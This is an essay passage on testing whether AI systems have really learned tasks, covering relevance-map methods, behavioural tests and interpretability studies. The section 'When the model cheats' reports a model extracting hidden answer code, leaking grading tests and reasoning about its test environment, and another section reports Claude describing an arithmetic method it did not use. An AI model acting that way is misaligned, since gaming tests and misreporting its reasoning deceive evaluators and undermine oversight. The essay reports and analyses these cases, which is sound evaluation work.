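This result covers the worst case, and real networks might rarely behave like A, B and C. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem is common. For a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, they prove that the sign of the score wrongly predicts the direction of the effect between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance on almost all the datasets. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on the images.

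The image result is only limited evidence about shortcuts. The researchers treated each pixel as a feature and changed one at a time, by up to 10% of its range. Deleting a copyright tag is a much bigger change because the tag covers many pixels. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that go all the way to the baseline. In models A and B, the score of 5 correctly predicts what happens if the brightness drops to 0. When several features interact, even this kind of prediction can fail, as it did for both LRP rules in the small network.

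*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scoring features separately can fail even for extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. But it also has a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, which suit a tag better than pixel-by-pixel scoring does.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and seeing what the model does. They work out how many trials this would take if the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, the chance of detecting this with n random trials is

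1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ.

Five trials give a 92% chance of detecting the effect, and the test never gives a false positive. But if the effect depends on ten features at once, a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 trials. At the same rate of growth, twenty features would take about 200 million, so nobody could search a whole photograph this way without some idea of where to look.

A relevance map can supply that idea, as it did with the tag on the horse photographs. The theorem is not an objection to this use of maps, because the conclusion depends on how the model responds to an edited photograph, not on the relevance score.

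### Whether the theorem covers LRP

LRP does not meet the premises as stated. Its scores add up to the output itself, so it is complete in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense only when the baseline's output is zero. Some of its rules also violate linearity. When x₁ > x₂ > 0, the small network from earlier computes 3x₁ − x₂, so linearity requires scores of 6 and −1 for inputs of 2 and 1. The basic rule gives these scores, but the positive-part rule gives 4 and 1.

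LRP still has this problem. If a network has only one input, conservation gives that input the whole output, so the pixel would again score 5 in both models. One variant of the basic rule can distinguish the models by giving some of the relevance to biases, the constants that most networks add to each unit's total. If A is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 5) and B is 5·ReLU(x − 9), the pixel then scores 0 in A and 50 in B. These scores correctly show that only B is sensitive to small changes, but neither equals the output of 5. In this example, the pixel's score can't both equal the output and reflect how the model responds to small changes.

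### Equally good models that disagree

According to a more recent theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the scores add up.

Suppose wolves always appear with both snow and pine trees. One training run might produce a classifier that relies on the snow, and another an equally accurate classifier that relies on the trees. A faithful ranking puts snow first for one and trees first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves snow and trees unranked, which makes it incomplete. The paper reports that a computer proof checker has verified the proof. It recommends averaging the scores over many trained models,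 which treats overlapping features equally but no longer shows which matters more.

Stability matters if someone wants to learn about wolves, because a conclusion about the animal shouldn't depend on which training run produced the classifier. It matters less for finding shortcuts, because an engineer about to release one classifier wants to know what that classifier relies on, and averaging over other classifiers could hide it.

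### Scrambling the weights

If someone replaces a network's weights with random numbers, an explanation of what the network learned should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. They randomized the weights one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first, and compared the maps before and after.

Gradient maps changed, and so did GradCAM's, which mark the broad regions that most affect the last layers of an image network. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed. With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost as soon as the scrambling began, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. Methods of this kind multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the outline of the picture appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

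In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training pictures. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new pictures. Some of the maps still highlighted the parts of a digit that a person would expect. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. This may help explain why Guided Backpropagation matched the planted tags so closely in the later experiments, whether or not the network relied on them.

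They also cite attacks that change a network's maps while its predictions stay the same.

### Why some LRP maps ignore the last layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) ran the scrambling test on LRP and related methods. Scrambling the last layers barely changed the relevance scores from several common versions of LRP, although those layers determine which class the network predicts.

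For the positive-part rule, they could prove why. At each layer the rule divides relevance into shares, and none of the shares is negative. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. If the explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and the explanation for "dog" with all of it on the second, this is what happens:

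| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.496 and 0.504 |

The difference shrinks to a fifth of its size at every layer, so after a few layers the two explanations are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, explanations converge in this way through any long chain of layers with no negative shares. Negative shares can prevent this. For example, if each unit passed on 150% and −50% instead, the difference would double at every layer.

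Their experiments used 200 pictures, mostly with two large networks trained on ImageNet. They applied each method to the score for the correct class and then to the score for a class chosen at random. The affected methods produced nearly identical maps for the two classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-part rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

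The maps also converged under the version with α = 2 and β = 1, which Samek and colleagues had recommended for many networks, even though it has negative shares. The basic rule avoided this problem because in these networks it amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input. Some researchers use the basic rule in the last few layers and one of the other rules in the rest. In one of the large networks, the last layers could then make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but they couldn't change which details stood out within a region. In the other, the maps still converged across the whole picture.

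### The defence of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the scrambling test is a poor way to rank methods. They blurred the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP found regions that mattered more to the network than those found by gradients or Integrated Gradients. The scrambling test roughly reversed this order.

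The scrambling test favors noisy methods. It gives a good score to a method whose maps look different before and after scrambling, so a method that produced random dots would do extremely well. Gradient maps of deep networks are often noisy, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network.

Binder and colleagues also point out that scrambling the last layers leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a good map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Some networks have connections that skip over layers. When the researchers scrambled one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still resembled the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

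Even in a network without these connections, strongly active units tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups of units are the same size, but every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any unit in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, random weights would give the less active group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time.

Another problem with the test is that its results depend on the task, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). When the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, both gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how the experimenter scrambles the weights.

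These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues still accept that maps should respond to changes in the weights, and they suggest using the test only to check whether the maps respond at all.

Their defence is much less convincing for the comparison between the cat and the dog, which used an ordinary trained network with no scrambled weights. The two maps were supposed to explain different answers, so both could reasonably leave the background blank, but they should differ on the animals. LRP's success in the blurring test doesn't show that its maps depend on the class either. Sixt and colleagues point out that ImageNet gives each photograph a single class label and that its photographs mostly show one kind of object. A map that highlighted the most prominent object would therefore do well whether or not it depended on the class. *Unifying Perplexing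 Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single theory of why methods like the positive-part rule produce clear maps and do well when researchers cover up parts of the picture, yet produce maps that hardly change when the weights are scrambled.

### The rules behind the best-known maps

Whether this affects the maps Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019 depends on which rules they used. Their main text gives only LRP's general formula, which covers both the basic rule and the positive-part rule. The squared-weights rule they used in the first layer of the Breakout agents never produces negative shares, but one such layer isn't enough to make the maps converge.

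The finding about the copyright tag holds in any case, because the classifier that relied on the tag was not a deep network and had no long chain of layers in which the maps could converge. The finding about the plain strips around the aeroplanes involved a deep network, but edited photographs confirmed it, as they had the one about the tag.

No such test is available for the Breakout agents. Sixt and colleagues found that with the positive-part rule, maps converged almost completely even in a network with six layers. If the later layers of the Breakout agents used a similar rule, relevance could still have moved to the tunnel during training, because the early layers were learning too. But the map for "left" would have looked much like the map for "right", and we could not have learned from either why the agent moved as it did.

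## What behaviour under changed conditions can show without explanations

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by changing the conditions of the test, without knowing what went on in the horse's brain. We might likewise use well-chosen tests to find out whether an AI system has learned a task, without explanation methods.

Bonard's proposal for testing whether machines can communicate is one version of this view. He compares the tests to language exams. Top scores in several English exams are enough evidence that someone is proficient, even though there is no agreed definition of proficiency. In its strongest form, the proposal treats passing the right tests as sufficient, but Bonard thinks it wiser to weigh the results with other evidence.

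*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to rely on behaviour: what researchers find inside a network may not predict what it will do with new data.

### Whether there are too many conditions to try

The usual objection to testing behaviour alone is that nobody can try every variation. Lapuschkin and colleagues offer explanations as a "practical alternative" to a fuller Turing test, because a few relevance maps take little computation and are easy to read.

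Suppose a tester lists 20 features that she could add to or remove from a horse photograph, such as a rider, a fence or a copyright tag. They can occur in 2^20 combinations, or about a million. But if each feature acts separately, 20 edits are enough, and testing every pair takes only 190 more. The number of tests becomes unmanageable only when many features matter jointly.

She could also use a random sample instead of a list. If a classifier correctly labels 300 photographs drawn at random from those it will be used on, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate in use is below 1%, because a classifier with a 1% error rate would have only a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99^300).

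So the number of variations is a weaker objection than it seems, and the harder problem is knowing which ones to include. A random sample helps only if the tester can draw it from the conditions the system will face, and even then a situation that comes up once in 10,000 photographs has a 97% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300. A tester who works from a list of features to vary will miss any feature that isn't on it. Nobody thought of editing out the copyright tag on the horse photographs, or of changing the padding around the aeroplanes, until relevance maps suggested it.

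Such suggestions don't have to come from maps. Jouaiti and Ma removed the speech from medical recordings, which anyone might think of doing. A broad change like this can show that something is wrong before anyone knows what, just as Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and only later found the cue. Explanation methods are most useful when the tester has found a failure and needs a guess about its cause, or has no obvious changes left to try.

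### Competence and performance

A failed test can also mislead. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies a capacity, from performance, the use of that knowledge. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Systems with roughly human accuracy sometimes make mistakes no person would make, and he asks when such mistakes reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial. He argues that a fair comparison has to put people and machines under similar constraints. For example, a network that receives photographs shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels might mistake a distant horse for a dog. Someone looking at the original photograph would find this absurd, but might do no better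 with the shrunken one.

Even a consistent failure doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. Yetman imagines someone who always lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round. She will get lost every time, although she has an accurate map and is using it.

To learn from a failure, the tester needs a second condition that has the same obstacles but keeps the suspected cue. Pfungst's ordinary trials, in which the questioner knew the answer, were that condition.

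When AI systems are compared with humans, the human side needs checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics seldom ask how the human equivalent was chosen and scored.

### Changing the details of a question

Researchers can test language models by changing the details of a question but not the method needed to solve it. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school arithmetic questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on every version. The models of the time generally did worse when the numbers changed, which suggests that part of their original scores came from having seen the questions, or very similar ones, in training.

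The models did much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one question, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. This result is harder to interpret, because pupils learn that every number in a school problem is there to be used, and a child who subtracted 5 might still understand addition. Giving people the same altered questions would help show whether the mistake comes from a lack of understanding or from this convention. The scores are out of date, since current models are far stronger at mathematics, but researchers can still use the design to detect a model that has memorised a test.

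Vafa and colleagues mention a similar result from chemistry, in which language models made inconsistent predictions about a molecule when researchers wrote it in different notations. A molecule's properties can't depend on the notation, so at least one of the predictions must be wrong. But the model might know the chemistry and have trouble reading one of the notations. Asking it to translate between them first would test that.

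### Orbits and the law behind them

Vafa and colleagues used a more ambitious test to find out whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Johannes Kepler did has also learned Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. In the seventeenth century, Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had worked out that their orbits are ellipses. Newton's later law explains why the orbits are ellipses and also applies to many other problems.

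A transformer, the type of network used in language models, was trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how closely predictions match the truth, and 1 is a perfect match). When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had repeated the planet's last position.

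Then they changed the task. They gave the network some examples of the force on a planet, trained it a little further, and had it predict the force in other cases. Someone who knows Newton's law needs very few examples to do this, so the way a system generalises from a few examples is evidence of what it has already learned. Finally, they used a program to search for a simple formula that fitted the network's predictions. They did this five times, with a different sample of solar systems each time. Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them:

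| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. As a control, the researchers gave a very simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

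However, the control had the advantage of receiving the masses, which the transformer had to infer. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its own mass, so the path reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, which Newton's formula requires. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two forces from every test system in the extra training. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements do reveal both. This time the formula was m₁/e^r. The force now weakens with distance, but the law is still wrong, so the missing masses probably don't explain the whole failure.

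The researchers found something similar in Othello. Their networks almost always predicted legal moves, but when they retrained one to output the position of every piece, its mistakes often left the set of legal moves unchanged. It seemed to track the board only as far as its original task required. Such networks do carry other information about the board, though. After further training, a transformer that had learned Othello correctly identified which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that started from scratch.

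Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models from 2025. They gave each model the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Firestone's distinction applies here, because these models were trained on a great deal of physics and might have learned Newton's law without recognising the numbers as forces. Repeating the test with the numbers labelled would show how much of the failure was due to the missing labels.

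### Why the orbit network failed

The force test revealed a failure but not its cause. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label. The labels didn't indicate which bins were adjacent, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues tried to calculate each bin's true position from the network's representation of it, and got an R² of only 0.86. With such an imprecise representation of position, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

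They then trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, adding some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An example suggests why. Suppose one of a planet's coordinates is 10 and then 12. With no force acting on it, the planet would continue to 14. If it reaches 13.5 instead, the force accounts for the difference of 0.5. A network given only two positions has to calculate something like this force to predict the next one, whereas a network given a hundred can fit a curve through them.

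The networks that saw more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone who chose between them by test score would choose one that fits ellipses. Fitting ellipses isn't a shortcut if the task is to predict planets around a single sun, because those orbits are ellipses. But it would give wrong predictions if a second star came close, while Newton's law would still predict the orbits correctly.

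Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to cope better with such unfamiliar cases, though they call this speculation. Their evidence is that they could read the force from the network's internal activity, but this doesn't establish that the network would use it in a new task. Their simulations were also easier, since gravity had the same strength in every one. The obvious next step would be to put their networks through Vafa and colleagues' force test.

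### When the model cheats

Behavioural tests are harder to interpret when a system can pass them in ways the testers never considered. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

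| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* (2026), METR designed only 5 of its 228 tasks to take 16 hours or more.

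METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how often the model does the work we asked for. It is less suitable for measuring competence, because looking up an answer doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem itself. METR could find out more by fixing the bugs and running the same tasks again. It thinks the model isn't far ahead of its competitors, but it bases this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

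METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment. Results from changed conditions apply to ordinary use only if the system doesn't treat a test as a special case. Hans didn't know he was in an experiment, but a model that recognises one might behave well only while it lasts. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults could simply be better at avoiding detection.

### Unfamiliar games

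Testers can make memorised answers much less useful by inventing new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model on the same games.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

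| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and summarise old moves. With the official harness, it had been starting almost afresh at every move. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its diagnosis.

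This looks like a failure of performance, not competence. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. By the rule Millière and Rathkopf use, we should excuse a failure only if it comes from something that plays no part in the system's successes, and losing one's memory seems to qualify. ARC Prize doesn't quite agree. It thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where part of the challenge is deciding what to write down. Both positions are reasonable because the two harnesses test different abilities, but comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

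At maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Although people can solve all the games, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public ones.

Astra's results are strong evidence that it didn't rely on stored answers, since the games were unfamiliar, or on blind trial and error, which would have taken many more moves. ARC Prize goes further and says that Astra builds compact models of the rules. It cites notes that Astra wrote with the standard harness, recording positions, planned moves and the effects of each control in its own shorthand. But Astra scored 99.9% with the other harness, where ARC Prize can't see its reasoning, so there is less evidence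 about how it achieved its best score.

In a separate set-up, ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added the rules of combat, and later a model of the patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This resembles what Ryle expected of an intelligent performer, who notices mistakes and learns from them. People can also read the programs to see what each one does. A harder test would be to reverse a rule Astra had already learned and count how many moves it took to detect the change.

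## What the inner workings of networks show

A program that has stored the answer to every sum it will be given produces the same answers as a program that adds. Relevance scores are little help in telling them apart, because both programs use all four digits of "36 + 59", and changing any digit changes the answer. Some scores, such as Shapley values, can't differ between the two programs at all, because they depend only on how the output changes with the input. Researchers have to study what happens between the input and the answer to find out how a network does a sum or gets from one fact to another.

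### Relevance scores inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the other part, called an MLP, processes each token's numbers separately.

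LRP's original rules divide relevance among signals that a unit adds together, but attention also multiplies signals. In 2024, Reduan Achtibat and colleagues extended LRP to transformers with AttnLRP, which has rules for these multiplications. When two signals multiply, each receives half the product's relevance, so if 3 × 4 gives 12, the 3 and the 4 each receive 6. AttnLRP also scores units inside the network, which helps researchers find the ones that mattered. But a unit with a high score for "36 + 59" might hold the stored answer 95, or it might only detect that the answer ends in 5.

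Researchers who want to know what a network's units do look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To test a proposed circuit, they may delete a component's signal or replace it with its average or with the signal from a different input.

### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They used 30% of these for training and kept the rest as a test.

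The network soon got every training question right but did badly on questions it hadn't been trained on, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on those other questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The angle for a number a is wa, where

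w = 2πk / 113

and k is the number of times that the positions from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. To add a and b, the network uses a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 on this clock. With k = 1, 13 scores 1 but 14 scores 0.998, so a tiny error could make the network choose wrongly. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, 13 would score 5 and 14 would score about −2.

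The researchers tested this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse. When they deleted everything except the five, its loss, which measures its error, fell by 70%. The network computes its answer from ten directions in its internal activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Without those ten directions, its loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

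They then ran similar tests on versions of the network from earlier in training, and found three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learned the training answers without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400.** Its answers to the training questions came to depend more and more on the five frequencies, but it still did badly on the test.
- **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000.** The network lost its memorised answers, and its test accuracy shot up.

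Training penalised large weights, and the circuit needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Without this penalty or something like it, the network never switched from memorised answers to the circuit.

During circuit formation, the network kept answering the training questions correctly while its method changed. Its test results barely reflected this change. A lookup table like Blockhead's could also score perfectly on all 12,769 questions, but researchers could tell from the weights that this network calculates its answers.

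This was one small network, and understanding it took a lot of manual work. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task, and simple networks without attention use many more frequencies than transformers do. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares how a network acquires its frequencies to a lottery in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start.

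### Arithmetic by partial rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and they seem to perform it less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of these models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

To find the components that mattered, they replaced one component's signal with its signal from a different sum, such as 21 + 17. They measured the effect as

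E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ],

where r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other sum (38), and P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. Suppose that swapping one component raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. Then E is ½ (4 + 1) = 2.5. If the swap made no difference, E would be 0.

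A few attention units carried the numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produced the answer. When everything outside this circuit was replaced with its average signal, the circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the result of averaging everything and 1 is the full model. A high score required only about 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5%, in each of the later layers.

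Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One of them responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. No rule like this can pick out 158 by itself, but several together can. In this simplified example, three invented rules each add a point to the numbers they favour:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
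| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they defined the types after looking at what the neurons did and counted an overlap of just over 60% as a match. In a better test, they deleted the neurons for one rule and compared 100 sums that the rule covers with 100 that it doesn't. They conclude that the rules together explain most of the model's accuracy, and that the model neither follows a single algorithm nor memorises the sums. But they looked for the circuit using only sums the model got right, so the score of 0.96 doesn't cover its mistakes.

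### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, released in October 2024. Neurons in a model of this size are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute model to imitate Claude's MLPs with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features contributed to one another and to the answer.

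*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) summarises what this kind of analysis found for 36 + 59. Working in parallel, one mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, another computed its last digit as 5, and another computed its last two digits as 95. Their combined output favoured 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but Claude hadn't used it. Claude was trained on many explanations of the schoolbook method, so it could produce one without access to its own calculation. Anyone who relied on its explanation would have been wrong about its strategy, even though its answer was correct.

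### From Austin to Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. A relevance map would probably highlight "Dallas" and "capital" in both cases.

The graph suggested that Claude reached "Austin" by two routes. In one, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The other was more direct and skipped Texas. The researchers then suppressed groups of features in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made Claude name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that prepare Claude to name a capital made it give an answer that wasn't a capital.

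In another test, the researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then gave the wrong answer they had predicted, "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This result also meets Yetman's condition that a representation must help cause the behaviour. When the researchers used places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to make the new features much stronger to change the answer.

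The researchers used the same approach to study planning. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Replacing them at the line break with a feature for "green" changed how likely Claude was to end the second line on a different word, but doing this at other points had no effect. This is much better evidence of planning than the relevance maps of the Breakout agent, because the researchers changed the supposed plan and the outcome changed too. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

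### Explanations of a substitute

The features in these graphs belong to the substitute model, which doesn't imitate Claude perfectly. The researchers correct for the difference on each prompt, but they can't interpret the correction. They also treat Claude's attention as given, so the graphs don't explain why Claude copied information from one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successful cases.

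Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a substitute counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, even though it may produce them by a different mechanism. Findings about the substitute may therefore not hold for the original. Šekrst and Geld accept that the Dallas test partly answers this objection, because the change made Claude itself answer "Sacramento". If the graph had been badly wrong about Claude, the change would probably not have had the predicted effect.

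Some of the other checks provide weaker evidence than they appear to. The researchers intervene by holding Claude's activity at chosen values up to a certain layer. Features before that layer are bound to change as the graph predicts, so only effects after it can count as evidence. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat changes in the model's answer as the most important test.

The "California" features might also carry information about "Sacramento", since they came from a prompt with that answer. An easy test would be to insert them into a question about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If they represent California, Claude should answer "Los Angeles".

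### Putting internal activity into English

Researchers have since tried to explain newer models with less work. In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced natural language autoencoders, which Šekrst and Geld describe in detail. One copy of a model turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a few short English phrases. Another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the phrases alone. Training rewards phrases that lead to a close reconstruction.

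The reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in activity for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and an older model. Each autoencoder covers only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes treated an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. The phrases mentioned Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another test, Claude ignored a tool's output and repeated its own earlier answer. The phrases indicated that it was using a stored answer, and a feature graph showed the same thing. For the rhyming couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the phrases and converted the change back into internal activity. Claude then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time.

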